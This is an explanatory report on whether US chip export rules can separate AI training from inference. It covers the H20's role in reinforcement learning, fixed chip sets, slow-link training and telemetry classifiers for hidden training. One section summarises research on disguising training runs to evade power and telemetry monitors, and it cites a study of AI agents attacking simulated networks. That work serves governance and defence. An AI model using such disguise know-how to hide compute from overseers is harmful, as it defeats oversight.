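advantage = (score − average score for the problem) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute.

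Finally, the chips run forward and backward passes over the attempts and change the parameters to make tokens from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The chips that generate text receive the new parameters, and the next round begins.

Generation might seem like the cheap part, since it takes two operations per parameter for each token while the update takes six. But according to Somala, chips typically reach only about 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training. At 10 and 40 per cent, the relative times are:

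generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20
update: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

Generation would then take 57 per cent of the chips' time, which is close to several measurements. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49 per cent of an average step in one test and 58 per cent in another with longer answers. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 32 H800s to train a model to fix software. Generation took 54 per cent of the time and the update 23 per cent. Much of the rest was spent setting up the simulated computers in which the model worked.

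Long answers raise the share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies that put it at about 70, 85 and over 90 per cent. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70 per cent for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The longest attempt often determines how long a step takes. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) describes a mixture of reinforcement learning and distillation in which generation took 336 of the 353 seconds in an average step, with the parameter update running at the same time.

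Other figures are in chips or operations rather than time. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports using 512 H200s to train a model to operate a computer, with half of the chips assigned to generation. Prime Intellect used about 4.5 times as many operations for inference as for updates, partly because it discarded problems on which every attempt got the same score and generated more attempts as replacements.

The largest example is Beam, a model from the American company Reflection AI. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, or about 135,000 chip-days. Reinforcement learning then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating attempts for every chip updating the model. If all the chips were in use throughout, generating attempts, which is inference, took about 240,000 chip-days, more than all of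 pre-training.

### Using H20s and H800s together

A developer can generate attempts on one cluster and update the model on another with different chips, passing only the attempts and new parameters between them.

A company that has both H20s and H800s can benefit from using them together. Yan and colleagues found that an H20 generates tokens nearly as fast as an H800, and that each token costs 2.72 times as much on an H800. They compared 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixture of 24 of each, all at roughly the same rental cost. The mixture trained models up to 1.5 times as fast as the best comparable system that used only one kind of chip.

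The benefit is larger for a company that already has H800s and simply adds H20s. If generation takes a share g of the H800s' time and the H20s take over all of it, the most the company can gain is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

If generation takes half of the training time, training becomes up to twice as fast, and at 80 per cent, up to five times as fast. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns against expecting the higher figure. It reports that separating generation from updates usually saved 25 to 50 per cent of the time, because updates took about as long as generation. Speedups of three to five times would need very long attempts and light updates.

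For the same money, H20s are faster than H800s at some kinds of generation and slower at others. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time. On a game with many short turns, the model had to keep reading new text, which depends on arithmetic speed, and the H800s took as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time. AI agents that edit software or browse the web also tend to take many turns, so the H20 may be less useful for training agents than for training models to reason at length.

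Chinese companies have used this arrangement outside the laboratory. Gao and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, tested their system on separate clusters of H800s and H20s. Alibaba then used it for a week on more than 3,000 accelerators to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product, Qoder.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use inference to produce training data. They can have a strong model write worked solutions, discard the bad ones, and train another model on the rest. The compute needed for generation depends mainly on the relative sizes of the two models.

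For example, a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, needs 74 billion operations to generate a token. A student model with 7 billion parameters needs 42 billion to train on that token once. Generating the data takes 64 per cent of the arithmetic. It takes 88 per cent of the chips' time if they run at the same speeds as before, 10 per cent of peak for generation and 40 per cent for training. If the student is as large as the teacher, these shares fall to 25 and 57 per cent. Training on the same data more than once lowers the shares, and discarding many of the generated solutions raises them.

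In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student may train only on the teacher's text, as above, or it may learn the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which requires running the teacher during training. *Replay, Don't Resample* also times a version that learns from recorded attempts instead of generating new ones. Each step takes 110 seconds, including 79 for the update and 24 (22 per cent) for running the teachers.

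A company still has to make the recordings, but it can do so months earlier and in another country, then send them to the training cluster as ordinary files. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the chips that generate the data need updated parameters every few steps.

An H20 therefore adds little to pre-training but a lot to the stages that follow it. It helps most if the company already has some chips suited to training, as the big Chinese companies do. For such a company, H20s are a large part of a training system, even though they are described as inference chips.

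### Processors built only for inference

The H20 is a weakened general-purpose chip, so a designer who set out to make a processor useless for training might come closer to that goal than the H20 does.

The first processor from Groq, a Californian company whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, has no separate memory chips. It keeps the model in 230 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, which it reads at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, 24 times the H100's rate. But at one byte per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter model fills about 130 of these processors. At the 16 bytes per parameter that training commonly needs, it would fill nearly 2,100.

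Groq's processor could perform the arithmetic of training, and its peak 16-bit rate of 188 trillion operations per second is higher than the H20's. But its lack of memory and its software, which is designed for inference, make training impractical. The hardware therefore does separate inference from training, although it could still generate attempts or synthetic data for training on other chips. The drawback for legitimate customers is that they need a room full of processors to run a medium-sized model and can't fine-tune the model on the same equipment.

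US rules make no exception for Groq's processor, although it is bad at training. Its peak rate of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 6,000, above the 2023 threshold of 4,800. However, it would fall well below the January 2026 limit on memory bandwidth, which is meant to identify fast inference hardware. That limit would miss one of the fastest inference processors because it counts only "DRAM", the separate memory chips that Groq left out.

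In February 2026, the Canadian company Taalas introduced a chip with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, built into its circuits. The owner can make small adjustments in a separate memory but cannot replace the model. The chip is useless for pre-training and poorly suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, because the model being trained changes after every step. It can still generate synthetic data. At Taalas's advertised speed of 17,000 tokens per second, one chip could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day, though only at the quality of a small model from 2024.

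A chip hard-wired for a single model is close to ideal for a government that wants to sell inference capability without training capability. It may appeal less to customers, who would need new hardware for every new model. Such a chip was on sale by 2026, but only for a small model, and it is unclear whether anyone can make one economically for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The label "inference" on a product is weak evidence that it can't serve training. Google introduced Ironwood in 2025 as its first processor designed for inference, then offered it to customers for training as well. Slow links to other chips are also weak evidence by themselves. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) argues that the WSE-2, which Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer, escaped the 2022 thresholds despite being a powerful AI processor, because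 data that stays on one enormous chip doesn't need a fast outside link.

### Fixed sets

Another proposal would keep chips powerful but stop buyers from combining too many of them. Chips would come in a "fixed set" and could exchange data at full speed only with others in that set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces the idea to researchers at RAND, an American research institute. It also describes a related limit of 1 gigabyte per second on data exchanged outside the set, which came out of a BIS request for comments.

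This would be a severe limit by current standards. In the racks that Reflection used for Beam, each accelerator could exchange 1,800 gigabytes per second with others in the same rack and send about 50 to other racks. The limit would also have to cover a chip's connection to its host computer, because the owner could otherwise send the data through the host.

Suppose a company wants to train the 30-billion-parameter model on two sets of chips joined by a single 1-gigabyte-per-second connection. In ordinary training, the sets exchange gradients after every step. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 60 gigabytes and take a minute to send in one direction. If the calculations for a step take ten seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting. A rule would have to specify whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole set, because at 1 gigabyte per second per chip, a set of 64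 could send the same data in about a second.

The size of the set matters as much as the speed of the link. One rack of 72 GB200s, working at the same share of its peak as DeepSeek's H800s, could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run on its own in about 20 months. A set of eight H100s would take far longer and has only 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 40 billion parameters in the usual way. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and doesn't fit in that memory even at one byte per parameter. A set small enough to prevent the training of large models would therefore also struggle to run them.

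Other legitimate users would lose something too. LMSYS got its high H100 speeds by using 12 servers together, some reading prompts and others writing answers, which requires moving each prompt's record between the two groups. For DeepSeek's models, the record is about 70 kilobytes per token, so even one of Ant Group's H20 servers, reading 16,500 tokens per second, would produce more than 1 gigabyte per second. Climate scientists and others who run large simulations also need fast links. Replacing broken chips would be harder too, because the owner of a fixed set would have to buy spares with it or ask the manufacturer to authorise a replacement. Reflection, for example, kept 8 of the 72 accelerators in each rack in reserve.

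No manufacturer sells chips with a bandwidth limit that blocks frontier training but allows inference. Ansari rates limits in the chips themselves as "speculative" and limits on the surrounding network as feasible in the near term. Ansari found no quantitative study of which bandwidth would block frontier training while allowing other demanding work. Existing chips have fast links within a group, but they lack a lock that would withstand a determined owner.

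Supporters of fixed sets don't necessarily want to use them for China. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga suggested them as one way for less trusted countries to earn better terms under the AI Diffusion Rule. Under this proposal, a company in such a country could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if the chips had approved security features, but only 200 if they didn't. Burga opposed offering the same terms to China and Russia because a government with enough money and skill might defeat any of these mechanisms. Burga also accepted that some of the mechanisms would take years to develop.

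### Training over slow links

Researchers are also learning to train models with much less communication between chips, which would be a problem even for a lock that nobody could remove. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before the groups exchange their accumulated changes, average them and continue from the result. *INTELLECT-2* puts the reduction in communication at up to a factor of 100.

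In the example with two sets, 500 steps of ten seconds take 83 minutes. At the limit of 1 gigabyte per second, sending 60 gigabytes in each direction, one after the other, takes two minutes, so the sets would spend less than 3 per cent of their time waiting. In this simple form, each set must still hold a whole copy of the model, which is another reason the size of the set matters.

Researchers first tested DiLoCo on models with a few hundred million parameters. Ansari cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) then described how participants who did not have to trust one another pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Large companies are also interested. A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* in April 2026.

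These runs are still far smaller than the biggest ones in single data centres. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's training and less than a hundredth of 10²⁶. The method may not work as well at the frontier, where averaging many separately trained copies could reduce quality somewhat. But the largest of these models grew about sevenfold in less than two years, while a limit built into hardware would take years to reach the market and would have to last as long as the chips.

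Reinforcement learning needs even less communication between the chips that generate attempts. Prime Intellect used volunteers' scattered computers and sent each one 62 gigabytes of new parameters over the internet. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 0.07 gigabytes per second, far below the proposed limit. The volunteers' chips used parameters at least two steps out of date, but in earlier tests on a small model, a delay of up to four steps had done no visible harm. Training improved the model only slightly, raising its score on a mathematics test from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent, so the run is better evidence that scattered generation works than that it produces strong models.

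Fixed sets would therefore hinder pre-training the most and generation for reinforcement learning very little. A Chinese company could have each fixed set attempt different problems, then send the attempts over a slow connection to the H800s it already owns, which would do the training.

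## Whether anyone can check which workload is running

Ordinary accelerators can both train models and run them, so a rule on training works only if somebody can tell which a chip is doing. Cloud providers do not normally look at customers' programs and data without permission. They have to judge a job from outside, by its size, its electricity use and the traffic between its machines, or rely on a certificate from the chip showing what software it has loaded.

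### What a cloud provider already knows

Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers check workloads on behalf of governments, much as banks watch for money laundering. They interviewed six providers and found that the companies often already collect the necessary data to bill customers and keep their machines working.

A provider's billing records contain the number and type of chips a customer rented and for how long. A customer can hardly falsify them, and they set an upper limit on what it could have done:

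maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits, so it cannot have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips. The provider can rule out nearly all its customers this way without measuring anything. Billing records are little help with the few that remain, because a company with 32,000 H100s for three months could have used them to train a frontier model or to answer questions with an old one.

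The provider can learn more from how much power its machines draw and from the traffic between them. It can also read each chip's telemetry, the chip's ongoing measurements of itself, such as how busy its processor and memory are.

### Why training and inference look different

The chips in a large training run draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Inference has no such steady cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and the software keeps adding users to the batch and removing them.

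Training also produces heavy traffic between chips but little traffic with the internet, while a chatbot constantly exchanges text with its users. When a chip updates the parameters at the end of each training step, it mostly waits for its memory, so its current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the clearest sign of training.

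A single hardware measurement is not enough to tell whether a chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) ran 286 non-training jobs on an H100. In 101 of them, the chip did about as much arithmetic for each byte it read from memory as it does in training. Prompt processing looked especially similar to training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that numerical precision is not enough either, because some developers train large models with 8-bit numbers. It describes monitoring whether the parameters in memory change as more promising, but gives this only a medium feasibility rating.

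Reinforcement learning is harder still, because even a perfectly accurate classifier would label the chips that generate attempts as running inference.

### How well classifiers work on honest customers

Heim and colleagues outlined a process in which a provider first lists the clusters it offers that are big enough for frontier training. It runs known jobs on them and uses the measurements to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new jobs into categories. Customers who rent such clusters declare what they will run. The provider compares the declaration with the classifier's result and investigates if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

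As evidence that this could work, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier built on data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was about 95 per cent accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten model architectures. Catching somebody who is hiding a training run is a different task. Heim and colleagues added that researchers had mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

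Rahman and Tajdari ran a much closer test in June 2026. They used nine Nvidia chips, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, alone or in machines with up to eight. They recorded 1,404 runs:

- 867 of training, including 421 in which they disguised it
- 352 of inference, mostly with language models but also with image and speech models
- 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

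The researchers recorded nine measurements a second from Nvidia's standard monitoring software, including power, temperature, processor use, memory use and traffic to the host computer. They calculated 166 features from each 30-second stretch, such as the average power, how quickly memory filled, and whether the power rose and fell in a regular rhythm. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each stretch as training or not.

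The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. On runs it had not learned from, it recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. It was also at least 99 per cent accurate on each of the nine chips after learning only from the other eight.

These are good results for such crude measurements. But the tests did not include a machine serving many users at once, which is mostly what inference customers do on a commercial cloud, so the false-alarm rate in a real data centre could be quite different. A frontier training run also uses thousands of times as many chips as the largest test. Rahman and Tajdari think big runs will be easier to recognise because their chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested.

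### When the operator tries to deceive

An operator can change how a training job runs so that its measurements look more like those of permitted work, but this usually slows the training or reduces what the model learns.

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds both disguising workloads and trying to detect them, and produced 20 families of disguise. The original classifier, trained only on undisguised jobs, missed one family completely. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. But a regulator will not have examples of every disguise, so the more useful test leaves one family out of the training data and measures how often the classifier catches it.

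In that test, accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent across all 20 families, and 95.2 per cent without those designed by someone who could study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier most easily caught disguised training spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of it. It caught only 43 per cent of the most successful disguise, which worked on a single chip and drew on knowledge of those inner workings. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier would catch a capable opponent, who would look for the best disguise and use it every time.

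All of this assumes the measurements are genuine. A customer who rents a machine cannot normally change what the provider reads from it, but the machine's owner can report invented numbers or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore used a probe that the inspector owns, clamped around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, using 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI job. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

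They then tested four disguises, each against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a check for the dip in current raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. In the models for which they report the effect on speed, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.2 times as many chips to finish on time. A monitor that misses some hidden training can therefore still make it more expensive.

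A classifier that is accurate in one laboratory may be less accurate on another set of jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained to resist deception labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The ordinary version made that mistake 2.4 per cent of the time, but it missed one hidden training run entirely.

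A meter on a whole building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. With the best disguise, 13 per cent of runs went undetected for a whole day. In a small experiment with a real model, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

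However, they had no measurements from a real data centre and had to make their own assumptions about how inference draws power. The meter detects the regular cycle that training produces, but they warn that some lawful work may produce a similar one, such as large batches of offline inference or servers that only read prompts.

### Checking a declaration instead

An inspector can also check whether a chip is doing what its operator said it would do, which doesn't require examples of forbidden work. In Kimpson's version, the inspector records the chip's current during each permitted job and later looks for readings that don't match those recordings.

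On one H200 with a small language model, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. That is too little data to rule out six false alarms an hour on a chip busy serving users.

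The recordings have to be complete and accurate. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged all prompt reading as suspicious. If training gets into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. An inspector would have to supervise the recording, have it done on several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training jobs.

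An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared, and ordinary non-AI calculations also set it off. The monitor is therefore unsuitable for a general cloud, whose customers start new kinds of work all the time, but it could suit an exemption for one declared job. For example, a detector for training would be little use under the November 2026 exemption for recommender systems, because recommenders train constantly. Checking whether the work matches the declared recommender would be more relevant, although Kimpson tested this method only on a language model and a real platform would keep changing its software.

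An inspector could also rerun the declared work and compare the results. Because computers round numbers as they calculate, results can differ slightly between chips and batches, so auditors have usually had to accept approximate matches. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced language-model outputs exactly, including on different Nvidia chips, by recording enough about the original set-up. A match can confirm that the declared inference took place, but the chip could still have done other work.

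Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) address that remaining possibility in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* by using a record of power use to calculate how much computation could be hidden, whatever kind of work it is. They report that the limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work and account for the power it used. To do this, the inspector needs the model and the users' prompts, or a trusted machine that can process them in secret.

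### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are prohibited training and the other 990 are not training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier catches 9.9 of the 10 on average. It also wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the 990, or about 30 jobs. About three out of four alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies about 97 per cent of jobs correctly.

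| Assumption | Prohibited jobs caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 rates: 98.9% caught, 3.06% false alarms | 9.9 | 30 | 75% |
| A 5% error rate in both directions | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |
| The most successful disguise: 43% caught, 3.06% false alarms | 4.3 | 30 | 88% |
| June 2026 rates, applied only to the 50 largest jobs | 9.9 | 1 | 11% |

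The last row assumes that the provider first uses its billing records to exclude jobs too small to matter, and that all 10 prohibited jobs are among the 50 that remain. That leaves only 40 permitted jobs that could cause false alarms. For a rule about giant training runs, this filtering helps more than any likely improvement in the classifier.

Whether 30 false alarms are too many depends on how the provider responds to them. Asking 30 customers what they are running is easy, but a provider that disconnects 30 innocent customers can't expect to keep its business.

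A classifier also cannot tell lawful training from unlawful training. If 200 of the 990 other jobs were lawful training, the provider would get about 232 alarms, only 10 of them for prohibited jobs. The provider would have to separate those 10 from the rest by the job's size and the customer's identity, which the rules on users and quantities already rely on.

### Training split across several providers

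Excluding small jobs creates a gap, because a customer could split a large run among several providers so that each sees only a modest job. Banks have the same problem with customers who split a large payment to avoid a reporting limit. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training could in theory have been divided into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. BLOOM is an open language model from 2022.

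Seferis and Fist, whose work Rahman and Tajdari discuss, argue that authorities can detect such splitting. If every provider reports its training jobs to a common register, officials can add up those that seem to belong to the same customer. This depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. If a provider mistakes its part of the training for inference, it won't report it, and the total will be too low.

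Small error rates therefore compound. If four providers each have a 95 per cent chance of recognising their part, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. At 43 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. But two or three recognised parts may be enough to exceed the limit or to start an investigation.

They also need to know that the four customers are really one. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that apparently separate customers may be working together. This is sensible when a state may be behind them, but it makes it hard to clear any customer of suspicion.

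A customer might instead move a training run from one provider to another partway through. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it computes in total. A customer that rents 32,000 H100s for three weeks stays well below 10²⁶ operations, but its cluster is still large enough to attract attention.

### Asking the chip

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine, calculates a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint with its built-in secret key, as in a location check. A regulator can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program without seeing the customer's data.

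The H100 already has some of this machinery, but Nvidia built it to let cloud customers keep secrets from their providers, not to protect a regulator from the chip's owner. Ansari reported in April 2026, relying on a 2025 design study, that the feature did not yet work for jobs spread over several accelerators, which excludes every large training run.

A statement that a chip ran an approved program at noon does not establish what it did at one o'clock. To show that no training took place, the chip's records would have to cover all its time, for instance by counting every operation and attributing it to a declared job. Rahman and Tajdari say that trustworthy telemetry would need measurements the owner cannot alter, a signature that prevents anyone from substituting old readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

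In April 2026, Ansari rated methods for monitoring hardware. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) did the same in September for methods that apply when companies run finished models.

| Method | April 2026: hardware | September 2026: running models |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Usable now | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative clouds; near-term against deception | Near-term |
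| Power monitoring | Usable now to find large computing sites; near-term to identify AI work | Speculative |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Not rated |
| Attestation from a protected part of the chip | Needs research | Near-term |

Some of the differences come from the tasks. In September, workload classification meant logging which parts of a model handle each request, to distinguish writing code from recalling facts. Power monitoring meant measuring the energy each request used. Attestation scores better there because a company can run many finished models on a few chips.

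The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven of the September ratings and agreed exactly on five. The research has also moved quickly. In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, and Rahman and Tajdari published their test two months later.

### Privacy

Customers may object that a regulator has no right to monitor their computers. Even without reading any code, a monitor can reveal when and how much a company trains, and roughly when it might finish a new model. Many large cloud providers also compete with their customers in building AI. Ansari adds that monitoring could conflict with European data-protection law and that a corrupt or oppressive government could abuse it.

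Fine enough physical measurements can reveal some of a workload's content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. The usual reply, that these methods don't access the content, is true of the measurements Rahman and Tajdari used, such as power and temperature, which were taken once a second and contain no prompts, training data or parameters.

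Inspectors could limit this risk by recording less. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 per cent. Inspectors could also keep the raw recordings on a sealed device that reports only whether something looked wrong. Attestation could protect privacy even better, because a customer would disclose only the fact the regulator needs.

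Heim and colleagues also propose limiting the checks to customers who rent enough computing for frontier models. This would spare almost everyone else. But a government worried about developers splitting training runs into smaller rentals would have to check smaller customers too, which would reduce privacy for people who have done nothing wrong.

### Three places to look

Workloads are easiest to check on a cooperative cloud in the United States. The provider owns the machines and controls the software underneath the customer's, so it can trust its own measurements. It can also question its customers, and American officials can demand its records. Most of the technology needed is available, but the government has never put into force the rule it proposed in January 2024 that would require providers to report foreign customers' training. Providers also lose revenue when they turn away large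 customers, so they have little reason to check closely unless the law requires it.

BIS could make monitoring a condition of a US licence for a data centre in a third country. An honest operator can see as much as an American provider can. But the operator may get most of its income from a single Chinese customer, or secretly belong to that customer, which would give it a reason to falsify the telemetry. American officials would need their own meters, regular visits and the consent of the local government. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes would need continuous monitoring on site. A location check would not help, because the chips are where the licence allows them to be.

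The threat of losing future chips could deter an operator from lying about its workloads if monitoring were likely enough to catch it, but nobody has yet tested such monitoring in a working commercial data centre.

An American regulator can observe almost nothing about how a Chinese company uses a chip it owns in China. There is no cloud provider, so there are no bills to inspect. The owner controls the software, the network and the building, and the Chinese government has no reason to admit American inspectors. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the weather. Outsiders have to rely on indirect clues, like those IFP used in its case against Tencent.

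The chip itself would have to provide evidence of its workload, but its owner could disconnect it from the internet. Designers have therefore proposed chips that slow down unless their digital licence is periodically renewed. In a version Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that did not send a satisfactory report.

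Such a chip would have to resist tampering by an owner with a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited time. Ansari argues that even a state could not practically alter thousands of chips one by one, and that it would be enough if tampering left marks. But someone would have to inspect the chips to find the marks, and inspectors in China would again need the government's permission.

The technology is also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began now, the mechanisms would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, and the H200s already exported would still lack them.

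Chinese buyers might refuse chips that report to Washington and slow down on command. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but adding these functions would confirm the suspicion. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found no adequate method for monitoring or controlling inference when a highly capable state runs the models itself.

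## Whether a limit on training alone would meet the stated goals

Even if governments could detect any training on an American chip, a rule that limited only training would still have to serve the purposes of US chip restrictions. Those purposes, which BIS explains in the introductions to its rules, cover more than training.

### The goals since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly concerned with what the Chinese state might do with powerful computers, such as developing weapons, speeding up military planning and watching its own citizens. A year later it was also treating the training of large AI models as a danger in itself. In its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025), BIS linked the two concerns, reasoning that access to chips for training could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses.

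| Goal | How BIS has stated it |
|---|---|
| Slow rival frontier models | October 2023: cover chips that can train large AI models. January 2025: keep the most advanced models in trusted countries. November 2026: make it harder for companies from China and similar countries to train advanced models |
| Deny military, intelligence and weapons uses | October 2022: weapons, military planning and surveillance. May 2025: weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. November 2026: weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms and disinformation |
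| Keep a US lead | January 2026: maintain technological superiority, and ensure that the computing capabilities of the country receiving the chips do not exceed those of the United States |
| Preserve commercial sales | October 2023: avoid undue interference with trade. January 2026: consider sales of H200-class chips case by case. November 2026: exempt commercial recommender systems and encourage the world to adopt American technology |

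The first three goals are reasons to have export controls. Chips can be sold without controls, so the last goal means that BIS wants to limit the sales lost because of them.

### "Train" and "training or running"

In the summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred only to certain foreign companies' ability "to train advanced SI models", but in the background section it referred to "training or running" them.

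If the rule is meant only to hinder training, a data centre that just runs models for Alibaba is no threat, and BIS could exempt it as it exempted recommender systems. But that exemption would defeat much of the rule's purpose if the rule is also meant to hinder running models. The control fits this broader aim because it is based on how much computing power a customer can use, regardless of what the chips are used for.

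The rule's aim could still affect licensing decisions, because BIS reviews applications case by case. An applicant that can show its data centre will only run models, not train them, has a better argument if officials think the rule is about training. Companies can submit comments until mid-January 2027 and could use them to ask BIS which aim it meant.

The threats that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists also fit the broader aim. A spy agency that wants to break into computers or spread disinformation does so by running a finished model, and it may not care who trained it. BIS had already treated training and inference alike in January 2026, when it named both in requiring buyers of H200-class chips to "manage and limit" the computing services they sell.

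### Rival models under a perfect limit

A limit on training that worked perfectly would stop Chinese companies from using American chips for large-scale training, at home or in rented data centres, but would let them have as many chips as they liked for running models.

DeepSeek could not have trained V3 on H800s under this limit. Chinese developers would have to train on Chinese processors, the best of which in 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. IFP estimated that year that Huawei had enough parts to make about a million of them. Many companies would have to share these, and Huawei would struggle to make more. A limit on training serves the goal of slowing rival models better than it serves any other goal in the table, apart from sales.

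But a million processors is about 500 times the number of H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. If American chips handled all of China's inference, every Ascend would be free for training. American chips could also generate the attempts and synthetic data used for training on the Ascends. Even a perfectly enforced limit on training with American chips would therefore slow the development of Chinese frontier models without stopping it.

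### What more inference buys

A company that cannot train a better model can spend more computation on each answer from the model it has, which is called inference scaling. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

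1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run tests, and a hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has succeeded, but nobody can easily check 50 different plans for a military campaign. More attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

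Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested the other method on a 32-billion-parameter model. Whenever the model would have stopped reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent with no further training. The competition had only 30 problems, so the gain was about two more correct answers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found larger gains in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It gave models a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off.

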